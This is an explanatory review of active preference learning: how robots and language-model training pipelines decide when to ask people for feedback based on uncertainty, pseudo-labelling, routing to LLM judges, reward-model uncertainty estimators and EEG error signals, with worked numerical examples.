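This editing is necessary because a robot that assumes the person paid equal attention to every feature will take the varying distances as evidence that the person doesn't mind being near the laptop. It would then waste its first questions correcting that mistake. With the new prior, most of the uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so a robot that selects questions by ordinary mutual information will automatically ask about them.

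The researchers ask a language model ten times whether each feature matters. For irrelevant features, the prior is narrower the more often the model answers no. This works against people with unusual preferences. If someone does care about the apple, the robot still starts with a strong prior that they don't, so it has little reason to ask.

### How much the better questions helped

The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying either a sharp utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A simulated person first gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features, then answered preference queries. The researchers scored the learned reward by taking the 20 test movements with the highest learned reward and evaluating them with the true reward.

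Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited prior scored on average 13.0% higher than standard mutual-information learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had ignored both the distance to a bystander and whether the utensil pointed at them. The average better indicates what a designer could expect, since 30.8% is the best of many results. Narrowing the prior only for irrelevant features helped less than the full method, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

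Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task, ten for each of two neglected features. Each person tried the original and edited priors, with and without an explanation that named the neglected feature and asked them to focus on it. The edited prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and using both improved it most. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Even so, participants did not significantly prefer any of the four versions.

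Directing people's attention had a drawback in the simulations. If the person considers only distance from the laptop, the third question in the coffee example becomes equivalent to the second. It provides 0.26 bits instead of 0.47, and the answer no longer shows how much tilt the person would accept for extra distance. When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but the score then declined as the robot's estimate of how to balance that feature against the others got worse. Explanations combined with the standard prior did worse than the standard prior alone.

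Real participants, by contrast, did better with explanations under both priors, probably because the simulated person could weigh every feature perfectly without help, while real people find it hard to compare two movements on four criteria at once. But one participant had the same problem of balance and was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The researchers suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns more, but they have not tested this.

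### Does uneven behaviour show what people failed to teach?

These results depend on the robot's diagnosis of what the person neglected, but the human study did not test that diagnosis. Its 12 participants gave no demonstrations. Instead, a simulated demonstrator gave flawed ones, and the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrator had ignored. The study therefore supports the method for choosing questions but does not show whether a robot can identify neglected features from real people's teaching.

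Merker and colleagues collected demonstrations from 12 other people, who guided a real robot arm, but only after the robot had requested them. The initial teaching was again a fixed set, and the robot always named the correct feature. Both papers tested the detector only on simulated people who ignored the neglected features completely. This test was favourable because the detector's reference data came from simulated demonstrators of the same kind.

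The new demonstrations give some indirect evidence for the assumption that less attention produces more variation. When the robot asked people to focus on its distance from a person, their behaviour varied more on the other features. The spread in laptop distance, for instance, was 3.4 times as large as without guidance.

But the spread on the named feature also grew, from 0.022 to 0.099. When the robot named the laptop, the spread in laptop distance rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Some participants thought the robot wanted to see a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as possible, so more attention produced more variation. These figures measure differences between participants, whereas the detector is meant to measure variation within one person's teaching, so they do not refute it directly. But if a household robot pooled demonstrations from several family members, it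 could infer that nobody had attended to a feature they all cared about but disagreed on.

Low variance can also be misleading. If the laptop is always at the far end of the table, every demonstration will keep well away from it, whether or not the person cares. A habit also produces consistent demonstrations that don't necessarily reflect a preference.

The two possible errors have different consequences. If the robot wrongly decides that a feature was poorly taught, it discards good evidence and needs extra questions to recover it, as happened in some of the simulations. If it wrongly decides that a feature was well taught, it keeps a narrow prior around a value that may be wrong. Because it uses mutual information to choose questions, it will then tend to ask other questions, and the error can persist.

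In the study with the real arm, naming the feature raised the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the reward fell slightly when people had no guidance or only watched the robot's attempt. Naming the feature also let the robot assign it a high β and the others a low one. When the researchers used the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from weighting the features according to what people were attending to, and less from better demonstrations.

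### Learning which features to ask about

The methods above start with a list of features, so a robot cannot notice that someone failed to teach a feature missing from its list. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) presents a way to learn the features from what people do while customising a robot. This input is implicit because people choose options to try in order to find a good one, and the system uses those choices to learn what distinguishes the options.

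In the first study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. They chose videos, sounds and head movements to show, for example, that the robot was searching or had found something. The database held more than 8,000 options, and the search screen displayed up to a hundred at a time. The system recorded which of the displayed options people tried on the robot and which they passed over. Participants tried 73 options on average, spending about nine seconds on each. They could also choose their favourite from sets of three, which took 27 seconds per choice.

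A neural network then turns each option into a list of numbers, its features. Training uses groups of three, with two options that a person treated the same way (both tried or both ignored) and one that they treated differently. The penalty for each group is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two options' features, A and P are the matching pair, N is the odd one out, and α is a required margin. Suppose a person tried a chime and a bell but ignored a siren. If the squared distance from the chime is 3 to the bell and 2 to the siren, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 2. Training moves the chime towards the bell and away from the siren. Once the squared distances are 1 and 3, the penalty is zero.

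Dennler and colleagues tested the features on 42 new people, each of whom ranked ten sets of five behaviours. They compared these features with those from an untrained network, large pretrained models, and networks trained only to compress and reconstruct the behaviours. They also combined the exploratory data with two of the compression methods. With a simple linear reward model, a version that used exploratory data learned people's preferences most efficiently in 13 of the 15 tests, which covered three kinds of signal and five feature sizes.

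The exploratory data worked mainly as a supplement. Used alone, they gave the best result in only one of those 15 tests, while the combined versions did so in 12. The best combination varied between kinds of signal, so a designer would have to find it by experiment. When the researchers used a larger neural reward model to predict rankings of head movements, the untrained network did as well as the best trained ones.

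The method treats an ignored option as one that seemed irrelevant, but with a hundred options on the screen, some people may not have noticed it. Participants also tried options that had little to do with their own preferences, to see what the robot could do. Dennler and colleagues argue that these choices were still informative about other people's preferences, since the features transferred to a new group. That supports using exploration to learn features for a whole population, but exploration is a weaker basis for inferring what one person wants. Dennler and colleagues also expect people who already know the robot to explore less. The ranking study did not use uncertainty to trigger questions, and each person completed the same number of rankings.

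### A cooking partner that decides when to ask

BALI appears to be the published system closest to the full loop, because it combines implicit behavioural signals, explicit answers and an uncertainty trigger. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a cooking robot built to work out which dish a person is making. The person states a broad wish, such as "something healthy", and starts cooking. The robot observes each action, updates its guesses about the dish and asks a question when it is uncertain enough.

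However, it does not learn a reward model. A language model proposes possible dishes and scores how well each fits the person's words and actions. The robot selects actions that suit the most likely dishes and the person's stated wishes. It also asks clarifying questions, such as whether the person will use a pan or a bowl, rather than preference queries, in which the person would compare two behaviours.

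The robot asks a question when

H(g) > C(t) · log(n)

H(g) is the entropy of the robot's beliefs about the dish, and n is the number of plausible dishes. The highest possible entropy with n dishes is log(n), so the interruption cost C(t) sets the fraction of that maximum that the entropy must reach before the robot asks a question. C(t) is highest just after a question, which discourages repeated interruptions, and then falls steadily to a minimum.

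Suppose there are four possible dishes and the cost starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5. If all four are equally likely, entropy is at its maximum (100%) and the robot asks immediately. If one dish has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, entropy is at 42% of its maximum, so the robot continues without asking. When it does ask, it picks the question it expects to reduce entropy most. This is the mutual-information principle, simplified by assuming that every possible answer is equally likely.

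Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulations with recipes averaging about 23 steps. Methods that relied on words alone or actions alone led to 11 to 13 unnecessary steps per recipe. BALI reduced this to 4.9 without questions, and with questions to 4.1 using a small language model and 3.1 using a larger one. Questions also raised the share of steps at which the robot's best guess was correct, from 58% to 75% with the small model and 79% with the larger one. The robot asked roughly two questions per recipe.

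So most of the reduction in unnecessary steps came before the robot asked anything, and the questions mainly improved its guesses about the dish. The experiments did not compare the trigger with the same number of questions asked at fixed or random times, so they show that a few questions help, but not that the robot asked them at the right moments. The simulated cooks also made no mistakes. If the language model gave one dish too high a score after an ambiguous action, the entropy would fall and the robot would not ask a question, as in the pizza example.

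The evidence from real kitchens is limited to three trials with members of the research group who had not worked on the project. They said each action aloud so that the robot did not have to recognise it, which meant they were deliberately reporting their behaviour rather than signalling it implicitly. The robot also took 12 to 14 seconds to process each step, so a cook could have moved on before it asked its question.

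## Language-model training that asks for a label only when the reward model is unsure

The cooking robot asked roughly two questions per recipe. Training a language model on preferences may require tens of thousands of labelled comparisons, so developers have more to gain from skipping unnecessary ones. Several methods request a label for a pair of answers only when the reward model's uncertainty about that pair passes a threshold. None of them uses behavioural signals, but they show how a trigger works at this scale and what a learner can do with the pairs it doesn't ask about.

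### Labelling the confident pairs automatically

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, add a trigger to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the language model as its own reward model and scores an answer by how much preference training has raised its probability:

r(answer) = k · log(probability now / probability before preference training)

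Here k is a constant. A further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the method compares two answers to the same prompt. The size of the gap between the two scores serves as a measure of confidence:

C = |r(A) − r(B)|

If C is at or below a threshold γ, the method requests a human label. Otherwise, it records the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. Ji and colleagues call this a pseudo-label. The model then trains on both kinds of label in the same way.

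Suppose k is 1 and γ is 1.3, the value in the main experiment. If training has tripled the probability of answer A and left the probability of answer B unchanged, the gap is log 3, or 1.1, and the method sends the pair to a person to label. If training has made A five times as probable, the gap is 1.6 and the method labels the pair itself. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1.3 means a 79% chance that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer.

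At the start of training every gap is zero, so the method asks about nearly everything. The first 50 training steps produced only 24 pseudo-labels, but by step 950 there were 43,904. The choice of γ determines how many labels the method requests from a dataset of about 62,000 pairs:

| Threshold γ | Asks if the favourite's predicted chance is at most | Labels requested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 3,200 (5%) |
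| 0.5 | 62% | 5,800 (9%) |
| 1.0 | 73% | 13,000 (21%) |
| 1.3 | 79% | 16,000 (26%) |
| 2.0 | 88% | 37,000 (60%) |
| 4.0 | 98% | 58,000 (94%) |

### A guarantee for a different score

Ji and colleagues derived this rule from a theoretical algorithm that measures uncertainty in another way. It assumes that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, and scores each pair by

U = √((φ_A − φ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_A − φ_B))

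The matrix Σ accumulates the feature differences in all the pairs that people have labelled, so U is large when two answers differ in ways that those pairs did not cover. Suppose the features are length and accuracy, and people have labelled 99 pairs whose answers differed only by one unit of length. If Σ started at 1 for each feature, it now holds 100 for length and 1 for accuracy. A new pair whose answers differ only by one unit of length has a U of √(1/100), or 0.1, while a pair whose answers differ only by one unit of accuracy has a U of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm asks for a label on the second pair but not the first.

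Ji and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, this algorithm's regret is at most proportional to d²/Δ and the number of questions it asks is at most proportional to d²/Δ². Regret is the total reward lost by not always giving the best answer, d is the number of features, and Δ is the smallest difference in reward between a best answer and a worse one. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds, so in principle the algorithm can run forever on a finite number of labels.

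The proof works because each label reduces the uncertainty in the direction it tested, and d features give only a limited number of independent directions. The algorithm sets its threshold low enough that any pair below it has a remaining uncertainty smaller than Δ, which is too small to make a worse answer look best, so the algorithm loses nothing in the rounds when it doesn't ask. But to set that threshold, the designer has to know Δ or find a workable value by trial and error.

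The bounds do not apply to the DPO version, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, and the two scores can lead to opposite decisions about whether to request a label. If the two answers are identical, φ_A − φ_B is zero, so U is zero and the theoretical algorithm never requests a label. The gap C is also zero, but the practical rule treats this as minimum confidence and always requests one. U measures epistemic uncertainty, whereas C is small whenever the model predicts a close contest, whether because of that uncertainty or because people really are divided.

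### Labels saved and scores gained

Ji and colleagues tested the DPO version on two language models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. They took the labels from existing datasets, so no one answered questions during the experiments. The larger dataset, UltraFeedback, consists of AI-generated ratings. The results therefore show how many labels the method needs, but not how people would cope with its questions.

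| | Labels used | Average of three benchmarks | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-based, before preference training | 0 | 59.8 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-based, all labels | 62,000 | 62.8 | 7.41 |
| Mistral-based, with trigger | 16,000 | 65.9 | 7.20 |
| Gemma-based, before preference training | 0 | 61.1 | 5.59 |
| Gemma-based, all labels | 6,751 | 64.7 | 5.72 |
| Gemma-based, with trigger | 3,652 | 67.2 | 6.51 |

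The trigger reduced the number of labels by 74% in the first case and 46% in the second. The three benchmarks cover science questions, everyday reasoning and resistance to common falsehoods. The last of these, TruthfulQA, accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain over full labelling. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades written answers, the Mistral-based model did slightly worse than with full labelling and the Gemma-based model did better.

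Much of the benefit came from the pseudo-labels. When the researchers used the trigger alone, discarding the confident pairs instead of labelling them automatically, the Mistral-based model used 34,000 labels, a saving of nearly half, and averaged 62.9, almost the same as with full labelling. Adding pseudo-labels raised the scores and further reduced the number of labels requested. One likely reason for the further reduction is that a pseudo-label always favours the answer the model already rates higher. Training on it widens the gap between the two answers' scores, so the model becomes more confident without new evidence and fewer later pairs fall below the threshold.

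Asking for labels only when the reward model is unsure can also make the language model worse at some tasks. In the first version of their paper, Ji, He and Gu (2024) used a lighter form of fine-tuning and tested the model on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The model scored 27.9 before preference training and 29.7 after training on all the labels. With the trigger, it scored 28.5 using 32,000 labels, 24.4 using 24,000 and 20.4 using 16,000. Its TruthfulQA score rose, from 41.9 with full labelling to 48.4 with 16,000 labels. The published version leaves out GSM8K, so its averages cannot show whether the improved method still lowers mathematics scores.

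### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger model

Uncertainty can also trigger extra computation. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it gives a verdict. The reward model handles most pairs and sends the ones it is unsure about to DeepSeek-R1, so the routing problem is the same as when a person gives the labels. Because the judge here is a model, the method saves computing time, and its results show little about human effort.

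Their reward model reads both answers together and predicts the difference in reward directly. Xu and colleagues trained it on 6,766 human-labelled pairs and estimated its uncertainty with a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). Spectral normalisation limits how far the network's layers can distort distances, so that unfamiliar pairs should stay far from familiar ones in its internal representation. A final layer turns that representation into a list of features φ and a raw score g. The method then calculates

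u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ) and p = g / u

Here Σ is a covariance matrix that shrinks in the directions covered by the training data, and λ is a scaling constant. The term φᵀΣφ is the same kind of quantity as U² in the theoretical algorithm above, which uses the inverse of its matrix in place of Σ. When a pair is unlike the training data, u is high, so dividing by u moves the predicted difference p towards zero.

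The router uses only u to decide whether to call the judge, so it responds to epistemic uncertainty but not to noise. If u is at or below a threshold, the router uses the reward model's prediction, p. Otherwise it calls the judge, which can choose either answer or declare a tie. Suppose the threshold is 1.4. A pair with a raw score of 2 and a u of 1.45 goes to the judge, even though the reward model gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred. A pair with a raw score of 0.1 and a u of 1.05 does not go to the judge, even though p is close to 50%.

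They compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs, and RM-Bench contains 11,943 comparisons that test whether an attractive style skews a reward model's scores.

| Threshold | RewardBench: calls | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench: calls | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
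| 1.45 | 58 | 88.0% | 87.2% | 242 | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 274 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 1,285 | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 719 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 3,188 | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 1,270 | 91.6% | 89.1% | 5,270 | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Judge only | 2,985 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 11,943 | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, calling the judge on 43% of pairs achieved 86% of the possible improvement. On RM-Bench, calling it on 44% of pairs achieved 69%. Judging took slightly more time than the number of calls suggests, because the judge was slower on uncertain pairs. But uncertainty routing still did better than random routing when both used the same amount of time. With about 540 seconds on RewardBench, uncertainty routing reached 90.6% accuracy and random routing reached 89.1%.

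The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the router to train a language model. The language model trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions. Sending 18% of training pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random. Xu and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to train the language model but not the reward model, so the reward model's uncertainty about a given kind of pair never fell, and the router would keep sending that kind of pair to the judge. They suggest also training the reward model on the verdicts, and sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators.

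### Estimating uncertainty in a neural reward model

An SNGP needs only one network and one calculation per pair to estimate uncertainty, whereas other estimators usually generate several plausible reward models and measure how much their predictions differ.

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several copies of the reward model, typically three to five, from different random starting points and measuring how much they disagree. This is simple and works with any network, but training time and memory grow with every copy. The copies also share the same data and design, so they can all make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues, who used ensemble disagreement, called it "a crude approximation" and said it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of information, which measures how much an answer would improve later decisions.

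Xu and colleagues point out another problem with ensembles that score one answer at a time. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so copies of the reward model can disagree widely about the scores and still predict the same preference. A question triggered by that disagreement would be useless. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by measuring disagreement about which clip a person would prefer.

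Dropout is a substitute that takes less compute. The developer trains one network and switches off random parts of it at each prediction, so repeated predictions differ slightly. The quality of the resulting uncertainty estimates is disputed, and Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, cite work that found them poor.

The Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in each weight of a trained reward model from the curvature of the training loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weight changes. A sharper rise means that the data determine the weight more precisely. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. For a whole network, the approximation requires a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which is impossible to store for a language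 model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore applies it only to the last layer, which has about 512 weights.

This method is light enough to add to an existing training pipeline, but it treats everything before the last layer as certain. If the earlier layers represent an unfamiliar answer the same way as a familiar one, the last layer cannot distinguish the two.

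Cercola and colleagues combine the estimate with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible reward model at random and acts as if it were true. Their method picks the answer that scores highest under that model, then chooses a rival to compare it with, based on how strong the rival is and how uncertain the result of the comparison would be. On a standard two-dimensional optimisation problem, an equal mix of these two criteria needed the fewest comparisons. They also report better results from fine-tuning a language model, though the model had only 70 million parameters.

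Epistemic neural networks build the variation into a single model. The network takes a random number, or a short list of them, along with the answer it scores, and each value of this extra input produces a different plausible reward function. Training makes these functions agree where there are labels but lets them differ elsewhere. For Thompson sampling, the learner draws only two functions, finds the best answer under each, and asks a person to compare the two answers. It therefore rarely asks about answers that no plausible reward function favours. Drawing another function takes much less computation than training another ensemble member, but the design adds a component to the network, and the quality of its uncertainty estimates depends on the variation that remains after training.

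These networks can also represent joint uncertainty, meaning whether the model's errors on different pairs would occur together. If the preferences in ten pairs all depend on one unknown fact, a single answer may resolve them all. An estimator that treats each pair separately cannot detect this dependence.

### Updating after every answer

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, borrows the extended Kalman filter, a tool engineers use to track something hidden, such as an aircraft's exact position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the set of weights in the reward model, and each preference answer is a measurement. The filter keeps a best estimate and a covariance matrix, and revises both after every answer:

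new weights = old weights + K · (answer − predicted probability)

The gain K is larger when the weights are uncertain and the answers are reliable. For example, suppose a model has one weight, estimated at 0 with a variance of 1, and two options differ by one unit of that weight's feature. The model predicts a 50% chance that the person will pick either option. If the filter's noise variance is set to 0.25, that of a fair coin toss, K is 0.8. When the person picks the first option, the weight moves to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.4, and its variance falls to 0.8.

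Tracking uncertainty over every weight in a network with 5,000 weights would need a covariance matrix of 25 million numbers. PreferenceEKF uses a short warm-up run to find the directions in which the weights mostly move during training, and tracks uncertainty along 200 of them, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 numbers. Random directions also worked well when there were enough of them, and they require no warm-up data.

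On 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF predicted preferences at least as well as an ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and a slow sampling method. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five, mainly because it learns from each answer once, while the other methods retrain on all the earlier answers. In a calibration test on one task, its predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies most closely, although the ensemble did slightly better on a second measure.

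Despite the better estimates, policies trained on the different reward models performed about equally well. The main tests also used labels simulated from a single consistent set of preferences. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well. PreferenceEKF assumes one central estimate with uncertainty around it, which suits one person better than a group that disagrees. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models the size of large language models.

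Besides an uncertainty estimator, the learner needs a rule for using the estimates to choose questions. In these experiments, mutual information was the only rule under which all five methods did at least as well as with random questions. With disagreement or entropy, some methods did worse than with random questions.

### When the most uncertain pair is a poor question

A question can reduce uncertainty about the reward without improving the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that is learning to grasp blocks while its overseer answers questions about avoiding harm to people. The answers improve the reward model but don't help the robot learn to pick up a block.

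To demonstrate the problem, the researchers trained a simulated agent to cross a square and reach a goal, and compared three ways of choosing which movements to ask about. Choosing the movements on which the ensemble disagreed most, or choosing at random from the agent's whole history, often led to questions about places that the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned substantially faster when the questions were only about recent movements.

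The full method, QPA, chooses questions at random from the last ten recorded runs, without estimating uncertainty. In six simulated walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, it learned more from the same number of answers than two established methods that selected questions by disagreement. QPA also changes how the policy trains on past experience and reuses each answer on shorter clips, but asking about recent runs also helped on its own. Performance fell when the researchers drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the full history. A scripted overseer answered every question perfectly, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people answer wrongly.

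This problem arises when a learner keeps old behaviour and can ask about it, or when its questions come from a fixed dataset. Ji and colleagues' method can have this problem because other models wrote the answers in its datasets, and the model being trained might never produce them. Xu and colleagues' router is less likely to have it during training because it compares answers the language model has just written.

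The most uncertain pairs may also be nearly identical. A learner that sends people its 50 most uncertain pairs at once could ask nearly the same question 50 times, because it chooses every pair before seeing any answers. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prioritises pairs that are relevant to the current policy and on which the reward model has high epistemic uncertainty, then clusters similar candidates and filters them so that the final set is varied. In simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, DUO outperformed earlier methods given the same number of questions and tolerated some irrational answers.

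Researchers working on language models have reached similar conclusions. *ActiveDPO* (2025) favours pairs of answers whose gradients (the changes they would make to the model's weights) differ from those of pairs already labelled. In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton recommend choosing pairs that cover a wide range of answers and differ moderately in reward. This conflicts with Ji and colleagues' rule, which always asks about the pairs with the smallest reward gaps. A moderate gap is often more informative, because labels for nearly equal answers are mostly noise and labels for very unequal ones are predictable.

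*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also lists the simplicity of the question and the quality of the behaviour shown as useful criteria for choosing questions. Adding criteria can also lead a learner to ask less about the pairs it is most unsure of. *UBP2* (2026) ranks each pair by the average predicted chance that the first option wins, plus the ensemble's standard deviation. A pair with an average of 90% and a deviation of 8 points scores 98, while a pair with an average of 50% and a deviation of 40 points scores 90. The pair scoring 98 gets priority, although its answer is much easier to predict.

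### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A threshold saves labels only if confident predictions are usually right. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that their score overestimated accuracy even on ordinary training data. With γ at 1.3, every pseudo-label had a predicted chance of at least 79% of being correct, and many must have had a much higher one, but only 76% matched the dataset's labels. Noise in those labels does not explain the shortfall, because the predicted probability should already allow for it.

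The error can be far larger on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a reward model trained on short answers has learned to add 0.01 points for each extra word. If two new answers differ by 400 words, length alone creates a gap of 4 points, which implies 98% confidence, so the method doesn't request a label. It adds a pseudo-label in favour of the longer answer, and training on that label strengthens the bias. An estimator based on distance from the training data would have a better chance of detecting that such a difference was absent from that data.

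Xu and colleagues give some evidence for this. Their measure u was consistently higher on the two benchmarks than on data resembling the training set, and accuracy fell as u rose. But distance from the training data can't be used to detect mistakes on inputs that resemble it. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style is most misleading, the reward model was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. At the lowest threshold, which sent 44% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge, accuracy on this part rose to 65.3%. The judge alone reached 78.9%, so the router must have failed to send the judge many pairs that the reward model got wrong.

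Uncertainty routing was also weak on RewardBench's safety questions. At the lowest threshold, it scored 90.0% and random routing scored 91.6%. The difference is small and may be chance, but a method that is supposed to find the errors first should score higher than random routing.

Better estimators can reduce such mistakes. Evidential models, for example, predict how much evidence supports their own output. A designer can also check for mistakes directly by requesting labels for a random sample of the pairs the trigger would skip. If about three-quarters of the predictions are correct, 200 labels are enough to estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points. This sample would be small compared with the 16,000 labels in the main experiment, and it would expose errors that the trigger misses by design.

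### Replacing pseudo-labels with behaviour

None of these experiments replaced pseudo-labels with behavioural signals, so the effect of doing so can only be inferred. The main reason to try it is that behaviour provides evidence from outside the model, whereas a pseudo-label repeats the model's own prediction and so can never correct it. If users regularly copied the answers that a reward model confidently rated lower, that would suggest the model's confidence was misplaced.

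However, replacing the pseudo-labels directly with behavioural signals would probably make the labels worse. If a signal pointed to the preferred answer 60% of the time, it would be wrong in 40% of cases, while the pseudo-labels in Ji and colleagues' experiment were wrong in 24%. Behavioural signals would be more useful when many are combined. The majority of 100 independent signals, each 60% reliable, would point the right way about 97% of the time, whereas a reward model that is consistently wrong about one type of answer will repeat the error in every pseudo-label for that type.

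The learner would also have to model the signal's reliability. If it treated these signals as ordinary labels, the score gap would settle at about 0.4, where the predicted preference is 60%. That is well below the threshold of 1.3, so the method would start requesting labels for pairs it had already ranked correctly. If it instead treated the signals as almost always right, a short run of misleading ones could push the gap above the threshold and stop the questions, as in the pizza example.

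Behavioural signals are also hard to use with DPO, which needs a preference between two answers to the same prompt, because a chatbot user normally sees only one. A copied answer shows that the user found it useful, but not that they would have preferred it to an alternative. Behaviour may therefore work better as a check on the trigger than as a replacement label. For each type of prompt, the learner could compare its confident predictions with what users do, and request explicit labels where the two disagree more often than the signal's known error rate would explain.

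## Brain signals read only when the learner is unsure

An uncertainty trigger can also determine when to collect an implicit signal, which is useful when the signal is hard to collect, as brain recordings are. In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (BCI means brain-computer interface), Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm using brain signals from a person who wore a headset and watched it move. The arm slowed down for a brain reading only when it was unsure about a move. The person never answered a question or pressed a button, so the system combines an implicit signal with an uncertainty trigger but has no explicit feedback.

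The headset records electrical activity at the scalp as an electroencephalogram (EEG), and a classifier searches it for error-related potentials. These are small voltage changes that occur involuntarily when someone notices a mistake, their own or a robot's. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes the classic pattern in people who have just made a wrong choice. The voltage dips about 80 milliseconds after the error, then rises by a larger amount at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The response indicates that something went wrong but not what the robot should have done instead.

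### An arm that slows down for a verdict

The same group at Columbia University had already used these signals to teach a robot to navigate, taking a reading after every move. The arm had the harder task of carrying a block around an obstacle through a grid of 4,851 positions, where even the shortest routes took 33 to 41 moves. Reading the person's response to every move would have taken too long.

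Training had three stages:

1. The person watched the arm make random moves while a shortest-path algorithm labelled each one right or wrong. About 600 examples trained the classifier to detect an error response in the 0.8 seconds after a move.
2. A small network learned to predict whether the person would judge a move to be good. It served as the reward model, and the arm chose the move with the highest score. If the network's confidence in that move reached a threshold, the arm continued at full speed. Otherwise it slowed down, and the classifier's verdict became a new training label.
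3. Reinforcement learning then used a simple hand-written reward, with a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions and a small cost per step. The policy from stage two controlled the arm for the first 20% of this training, so that it reached the goal often enough to learn from success.

Because the last stage has its own reward, the arm can eventually outperform the policy it learned from brain signals.

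### What the confidence score counts

For each move, the network outputs one number for the evidence that the move is good and another for the evidence that it is bad. Researchers call this evidential deep learning. Confidence depends only on the total:

c = (good evidence + bad evidence) / (good evidence + bad evidence + 2)

The predicted chance that the move is good is (good evidence + 1) / (good evidence + bad evidence + 2). It helps to think of the evidence as a number of earlier readings, although the network has to estimate it. With a threshold of 0.5, three cases come out as follows:

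| Good evidence | Bad evidence | Predicted chance that the move is good | Confidence c | Does the arm slow down for a reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 67% | 0.33 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 83% | 0.67 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.83 | No |

In the last case, the arm takes no reading even though the prediction is evenly split. Ji and colleagues' score gap would trigger a label request here, as it does whenever the model predicts a close contest. The confidence score is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, and this even split counts as noise that further readings would not remove.

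That is correct if the person's own opinion of the move varies. But much of the disagreement here comes from the classifier, and the formula cannot separate the two sources. Someone may be certain that a move is bad while a classifier with 60% accuracy labels it bad five times and good five times. The majority of 25 independent readings would match that person's opinion about 85% of the time, so more data would help.

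It also ignores how accurate the classifier is. Four readings in favour of a move give a confidence of 0.67 for every person. Starting from even odds, those readings should raise the probability that the move is good to 84% if the classifier is 60% accurate, but only to 54% if it is 51% accurate.

The training method also does not guarantee that the network's scores reflect how many readings a move has. Its loss includes a penalty, with weight λ, that pulls the evidence towards zero. A fully flexible network that minimised this loss would give every move in its training data the same total evidence, 1/λ, regardless of how many readings the move had or how they split. The real network is small, and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so its scores can still differ between moves, but the case for the trigger has to rest on experiments.

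### What the trigger and the filter added

Wang and colleagues first replaced the person with a script that gave the right label 60% or 70% of the time. The learner received 1,000 labels at 60% accuracy and 300 at 70%. When it used the same total on every move in turn, instead of waiting for a trigger, the feedback policy from stage two scored 55% lower at 60% accuracy and 43% lower at 70%, on a measure that combines success with the length of the route. Without the trigger, the final policy at 60% accuracy was little better than one trained without human feedback.

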